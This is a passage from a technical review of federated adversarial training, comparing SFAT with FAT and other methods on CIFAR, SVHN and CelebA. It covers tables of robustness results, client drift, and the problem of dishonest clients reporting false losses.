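$$\|\nabla R\|\;\le\;\frac{\|\nabla L^\alpha\|+2\alpha\|\nabla A\|}{1-\alpha}$$

and let α shrink to zero during training. SFAT would then end as FAT, and the slack would only affect the route. With a fixed α, a remainder proportional to α has to stay in the result.

None of this would show that SFAT is better than FAT, because both of Zhu and colleagues' theorems compare upper bounds, and a method with a larger upper bound may still converge faster. Proving an advantage would require identifying a class of problems on which FAT provably does badly, for instance because local attacks make the clients' models diverge, and showing that SFAT's error on those problems has an upper bound below FAT's actual error.

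## What federated experiments measured

The case for SFAT over FAT depends on experiments, because the convergence theorems do not show that SFAT is an improvement. Nearly all of these experiments come from Zhu and colleagues, who designed SFAT to stop FAT from losing robustness late in training.

### The late loss of robustness

FAT's accuracy under attack rises and then falls during training. Zhu and colleagues trained models with three perturbation limits, tested them all with the same attack, and measured how far accuracy fell from the best epoch to the last. The table gives these drops in percentage points.

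| Dataset and training limits | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) | 6.33 | 11.16 | 13.06 |
| SVHN (1/255, 2/255, 4/255) | 4.65 | 5.63 | 6.43 |

They take the growing drop as a sign that stronger local attacks push the clients further apart. The drop may grow partly for a simpler reason, which is that a network trained on weak perturbations probably peaks lower and so has less to lose. They list the drops without the peaks.

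Robust overfitting, which Robey and colleagues saw in PGD training on one machine, is another possible explanation for the decline. FAT's clients have even more opportunity to overfit, because with ten local epochs in each of 100 rounds, each client passes over its own 10,000 CIFAR-10 images 1,000 times. But the decline persisted when Zhu and colleagues cut local training to one epoch per round, so long local training cannot be the whole explanation.

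### SFAT against FAT

The main experiments train fairly small networks on small images, using a compact convolutional network for CIFAR-10, another for SVHN, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments use five clients and promote one in each round, while the CIFAR-100 experiments use 20 and promote four. The labels are heavily skewed. With five clients, each receives 92% of the images in its own two classes and 2% of those in every other class. Training uses ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255, or 4/255 for SVHN.

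Zhu and colleagues also combined the slack with two alternatives to FedAvg. FedProx penalises local parameters for moving away from the global model, and Scaffold corrects each local step for the difference between the client's gradient and the average across clients. The table gives means over several runs.

| Data and averaging method | Natural, FAT | Natural, SFAT | AutoAttack, FAT | AutoAttack, SFAT |
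|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 58.13% | 63.36% | 29.17% | 31.66% |
| CIFAR-10, FedProx | 59.95% | 62.04% | 30.11% | 31.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Scaffold | 61.44% | 63.16% | 31.03% | 33.32% |
| CIFAR-100, FedAvg | 34.63% | 35.65% | 12.23% | 12.45% |
| CIFAR-100, FedProx | 31.93% | 34.87% | 12.01% | 12.44% |
| CIFAR-100, Scaffold | 39.98% | 44.13% | 15.29% | 15.80% |
| SVHN, FedAvg | 91.52% | 91.26% | 66.59% | 68.89% |
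| SVHN, FedProx | 91.00% | 91.19% | 65.76% | 68.84% |
| SVHN, Scaffold | 90.82% | 90.93% | 67.19% | 68.37% |

SFAT has the higher AutoAttack accuracy in every row, but the size of the gain depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, accuracy under 20-step PGD rises by 4.6 points, from 32.56% to 37.14%, while accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, rises by only 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack gain with FedAvg is 0.22 points, which is too small to matter in practice, whereas switching from FedAvg to Scaffold without slack adds 3.06 points.

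Changing the clients' local training can also help as much as adding the slack. MART, a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples, raised FAT's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32.58% to 36.27%. In the same comparison, SFAT with ordinary PGD training reached 35.59%. SFAT with MART reached 38.90%, a gain slightly smaller than the two separate gains combined.

SFAT also outperformed FAT with more clients. On skewed CIFAR-10 with 10 to 50 clients, it led by 1.4 to 3.0 points under PGD. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs divided among 455 clients, SFAT raised accuracy under PGD from 22.20% to 24.14%. On SVHN, with only a fifth of the 20 clients taking part in each round, it raised that accuracy from 69.63% to 72.37%. When SVHN clients held between 50 and 16,700 images each, SFAT with FedAvg gained 1.8 points under PGD but lost 0.4 points on unperturbed images.

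The figures for FAT probably come from its best round rather than its last. If 32.58% were the final accuracy, adding back the 13.06-point drop would put the peak at 45.64%, above the 38.18% that the same type of network reached when Zhu and colleagues trained it centrally on all the data. If 32.58% is close to the peak, SFAT raises the peak accuracy as well as slowing the later decline, and stopping FAT early would not be enough to match SFAT.

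### Reversing, removing and annealing the slack

Uneven weights might help simply by adding noise to the average, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether the ranking mattered by varying the weight of the lowest-loss client relative to the other four. Relative weights below 1 give Re-SFAT, the reversed method.

| Relative weight | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.47% | 24.36% | 58.64% |
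| 0.8 | 50.45% | 27.86% | 64.35% |
| 1.0 (FAT) | 57.45% | 32.58% | 68.87% |
| 1.2 | 62.26% | 35.83% | 71.72% |
| 1.4 | 63.44% | 37.17% | 73.12% |

(One of the paper's tables prints 36.17% for the last CIFAR-10 figure under PGD, but four others give 37.17%.)

On both datasets, accuracy under attack rises steadily with the weight. If the benefit came only from noise, the reversed weights should also have helped, so the ranking by loss must be informative. A relative weight of 0.6 only lowers one client's share of the average from 20% to 13%, yet natural accuracy falls by a surprising 17 points. The effect presumably builds up over many rounds, because each average is the starting point for the next round of local training.

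The rule for turning losses into weights also matters. FedSoftBetter, which weights each client by the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it could reach, scored 32.78% under PGD on CIFAR-10, almost the same as FAT.

The slack also lowered natural accuracy in ordinary federated training, where clients learn from unperturbed images. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the slack counteracts a problem specific to adversarial training, namely the extra differences between clients that local attacks create. Robust overfitting is also specific to adversarial training, so this result fits either explanation.

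Another experiment comes closest to separating the relaxed objective from its effect on the course of training. Zhu and colleagues gradually lowered the relative weight from 1.4 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.2 to 1.0 on SVHN, so that α fell to zero and training ended on the original FAT objective.

| Slack | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, natural | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FAT) | 57.45% | 32.58% | 91.24% | 68.87% |
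| Annealed to zero | 60.63% | 36.23% | 91.68% | 71.44% |
| Constant | 63.44% | 37.17% | 91.25% | 71.72% |

The annealed runs, which reduced the slack α to zero and so returned to the original objective, kept 80% of the PGD gain on CIFAR-10 and 90% on SVHN. The paper concludes that a constant slack may be the better choice, but if the relaxed objective were simply a better target, annealing should have removed most of the gain. The result suggests that the slack steers training towards a region that remains good under the original objective, or that it limits overfitting along the way. However, the best round may have come before α reached zero, in which case the reported figures would come from models still being trained with some slack.

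When every CIFAR-10 client held a random sample of the data, SFAT raised PGD accuracy from 37.43% to 42.78%, a larger gain than on skewed data. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 33.96% to 36.20%, above the 34.48% from centralised training, while natural accuracy fell by 1.9 points. A remedy for differences in the clients' data should help least when those differences are absent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the clients overfit in different directions even when their data are alike. That is plausible, but it would mean that overfitting is the underlying problem and the differences between clients are one of its consequences.

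### Lower drift may be a symptom

SFAT reduces client drift late in training. The table shows the average drift at round 100 on skewed CIFAR-10 and the PGD accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report for the same settings.

| Method | Drift | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, FAT | 23.49 | 32.58% |
| FedAvg, SFAT | 21.86 | 37.17% |
| FedProx, FAT | 12.61 | 33.84% |
| FedProx, SFAT | 10.81 | 36.75% |

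Within each averaging method, the version with less drift is more robust, but this does not hold across methods. FAT with FedProx drifts much less than SFAT with FedAvg but is less robust. FedProx nearly halves FAT's drift and adds 1.3 points of accuracy, while the slack reduces drift by only 7% and adds 4.6 points.

Restricting drift more tightly did not help either. When Zhu and colleagues raised the FedProx penalty tenfold on SVHN, FAT's PGD accuracy fell from 68.44% to 67.15%. A strong penalty also slows learning, so this does not prove that drift is harmless. The slack still helped when they cut local training on CIFAR-10 from ten epochs to one, which should leave clients less time to drift. FAT improved by only 0.6 points, and SFAT still led it by 3.9.

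Another group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), found consistent results in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*. They combined PGD training with FedAvg, FedProx, Scaffold and FedNova, which corrects for unequal local work. On skewed CIFAR-10, all four methods had accuracy between 26.5% and 27.5%, averaged over four attacks, although the last three are designed to handle differences between clients.

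The timing also does not establish that drift lowers robustness. When the five CIFAR-10 clients held unequal amounts of data, SFAT's drift at round 10 was slightly higher than FAT's (14.15 against 13.96 with FedAvg) and fell below it only later. If FAT's clients overfit to their own data late in training, the overfitting would increase drift and reduce test robustness at the same time, without drift causing the loss of robustness.

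### Accuracy client by client

In one SVHN experiment, Zhu and colleagues set aside part of each client's data for testing. All the figures are accuracy under attack.

| Client | Training, FAT | Training, SFAT | Held-out, FAT | Held-out, SFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.51% | 87.59% | 72.96% | 73.65% |
| 2 | 88.19% | 88.41% | 70.64% | 71.46% |
| 3 | 85.91% | 85.97% | 64.30% | 65.80% |
| 4 | 78.99% | 79.27% | 61.97% | 63.48% |
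| 5 | 79.17% | 79.04% | 66.57% | 66.62% |

On held-out data, the gap between the best and worst clients narrowed from 11.0 to 10.2 points. On CIFAR-10, however, the stronger clients increased their lead. Among the four most accurate clients, training accuracy rose more for those that were already more accurate.

In the table, the slack barely changes average training accuracy (83.95% to 84.06%) but raises average held-out accuracy by 0.9 points, which is consistent with the slack reducing overfitting. In another SVHN experiment, which held out no data, training accuracy rose by 2.2 to 3.5 points for every client, so there the slack helped the model fit the training data. The paper does not reconcile these two explanations of how the slack works.

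### Remedies on the client's side

Several other methods change what each client learns instead of how much weight its model gets. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the fact that a client's class proportions affect its model even if each class looks the same on every client. Suppose 90% of one client's images are cats and 10% are dogs. For a picture that could equally be either, training with ordinary cross-entropy pushes the cat score above the dog score by log 9, about 2.2. On a client with the opposite proportions, it pushes the cat score 2.2 below the dog score, so the two models disagree about the same picture.

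CalFAT builds the proportions into the loss. If $\pi_i$ lists the share of each class on client i and f(x′) the network's scores at the perturbed input, the client minimises

$$-\log\ \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(f(x')+\log\pi_i\big).$$

The added term supplies the difference of 2.2, so both clients can learn equal scores for the ambiguous image. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, all clients converge to the same parameters. The proof assumes that images of a given class have the same distribution on every client and that the network can represent the true probabilities. The server still averages the clients' parameters, as in FedAvg.

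On CIFAR-10, where a random split left most of each class with a few clients, CalFAT, which balances the classes, raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 46.96% to 64.69% compared with plain federated PGD training. Accuracy under PGD attack rose from 26.74% to 31.12%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest measure of robustness, rose only from 22.47% to 22.91%. On SVHN, plain federated PGD training scored 19.55% on unperturbed images, about what always guessing the most common digit would give, while CalFAT scored 84.15%. Zhu and colleagues' FAT reached over 91% on the same dataset with a different split, so accuracies from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

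Zhang, Li and colleagues propose DBFAT, which reweights examples within each client. It counts the PGD steps $d_i$ needed to make the model misclassify example i and weights that example by $1-d_i/\sum_j d_j$, so inputs near the decision boundary get more weight. A second term keeps the local model's predictions on perturbed images close to the global model's predictions on the originals. Their tests use 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round.

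Removing the weights lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.16% to 48.44%, and removing the second term lowered it to 51.04%. The first drop is odd because the formula gives examples nearly equal weights. In a batch of 32 examples that need five steps on average, an example that needs one step gets a weight of 0.994 and one that needs ten gets 0.938.

*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt*, by Hossain, Fime and Imteaj, presents FAML, which uses meta-learning to train a model that adapts quickly from little data. In its experiments, FAML's clients used only 20% of the training images, while the competing methods used all of them. FAML also penalises clients for departing from the global model's predictions. On SVHN, adding these penalties alone lowered PGD accuracy from 37.50% to 35.15%, because clients also copied the global model's confident mistakes. Adding a mask that filters out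 unreliable predictions raised it to 43.20%, so the penalties helped only when those predictions were excluded.

FAML's results under attack should be treated with caution. On highly skewed CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 37.37% under FGSM but 44.95% under BIM, even though BIM repeats the FGSM step and should lower accuracy at least as much. Several figures that Hossain and colleagues list under PGD for competing methods also match, to two decimals, the FGSM figures that Chen and colleagues published, so not every method was rerun.

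The table collects the CIFAR-10 results on skewed data. Each row compares a method with a baseline from the same paper.

| Method and baseline | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFAT, against FAT | 58.13% → 63.36% | 29.17% → 31.66% |
| CalFAT, against federated PGD training | 46.96% → 64.69% | 22.47% → 22.91% |
| DBFAT, against federated PGD training | 15.27% → 52.24% | 8.63% → 21.20% |
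| DBFAT, against its strongest competitor | 48.23% → 52.24% | 19.43% → 21.20% |
| FAML, against CalFAT | 61.00% → 62.25% | 25.66% → 26.52% |

DBFAT's gain over PGD training looks very large because the PGD baseline had nearly collapsed. Its gain over the strongest competitor, which trains on mixtures of original and perturbed images, is 1.8 points. SFAT's gain of 2.5 points is respectable beside these, but only the last row compares two methods that both change how skewed clients are treated.

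### Missing classes, shared data and other attacks

Label skew also limits which misclassifications a local attack can produce. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FedAPT*, call this the class information gap. If ten clients each hold ten of 100 classes, a client's attack can make the model mistake its images only for the other nine classes it holds, while an attacker at test time can target any of the other 99. Reweighting clients can't fix this, because no client's update reflects attacks toward classes that client lacks.

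FedAPT adapts CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, by training a small set of added inputs called prompts and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Clients share a summary of their class names, which a small network uses to generate image prompts, so each client's training also reflects classes for which it has no images. The server gives all participating clients equal weight. Zhai and colleagues report an improvement of 11.49 points over existing methods under 100-step PGD, along with higher accuracy on unperturbed images. They train with ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to larger perturbations.

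Sharing some data between clients addresses the skew more directly, but it gives up part of the privacy that motivates federated learning. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) uses this approach for federated adversarial training.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests a weaker attacker, who computes perturbations on a different model and transfers them to the federated one. On evenly split CIFAR-10, the FAT baselines kept 78% to 84% accuracy against these attacks. On SVHN, the paper's own defence beat FAT by about six points under transferred BIM attacks. The accuracies are high because the attacker has limited access, so they are compatible with the roughly 30% accuracy that FAT retains under AutoAttack.

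None of these comparisons independently reruns SFAT. CalFAT predates SFAT, and DBFAT appeared at about the same time, but the later tests of FedAPT against five methods and of FAML against eight also omit SFAT. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the journal version of SFAT. The accuracies above therefore depend on one group's code and choice of settings, including an α tuned separately for each dataset and averaging method.

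### When a client reports a false loss

SFAT's server relies on the losses that clients report. If one of five equal clients always reports zero, the server promotes it in every round and gives it a larger share of the average. The server never promotes the other four, so differences among their losses no longer affect the weighting.

Plain averaging has no protection against extreme parameters, so one malicious client can ruin the global model by multiplying its parameters by a thousand, whatever loss it reports. This is a more direct attack than reporting a false loss.

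Defences against such clients usually replace the average with a rule that limits outliers, such as the median of each coordinate. In *FedEMA-Distill*, Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir (2026) apply a median or a trimmed mean to the clients' predictions on a small public dataset, and find that this stabilises ordinary federated training with up to 10–20% dishonest clients. A server with public data could also run its own attack on each client's model and rank the clients by the losses it measures. It would then not need to trust reported losses, but the public images might not represent every client's data.

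Skewed data make outlier rules less reliable, because an honest client with unusual classes can look dishonest. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that limits the tolerable share of dishonest clients to 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the differences between honest clients' gradients grow with the length of their average gradient. The limit is one half if B = 0 and one tenth if B² = 8.

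For regression with fresh data in each round, Toso and colleagues prove that the share of dishonest clients can be anything below one half if the batches are large enough. Some error remains, and it grows with that share and with the differences between the honest clients' true models. Label skew like that in Zhu and colleagues' experiments is therefore likely to make false updates harder to detect, and a median could discard the update from the only client that holds a particular class.
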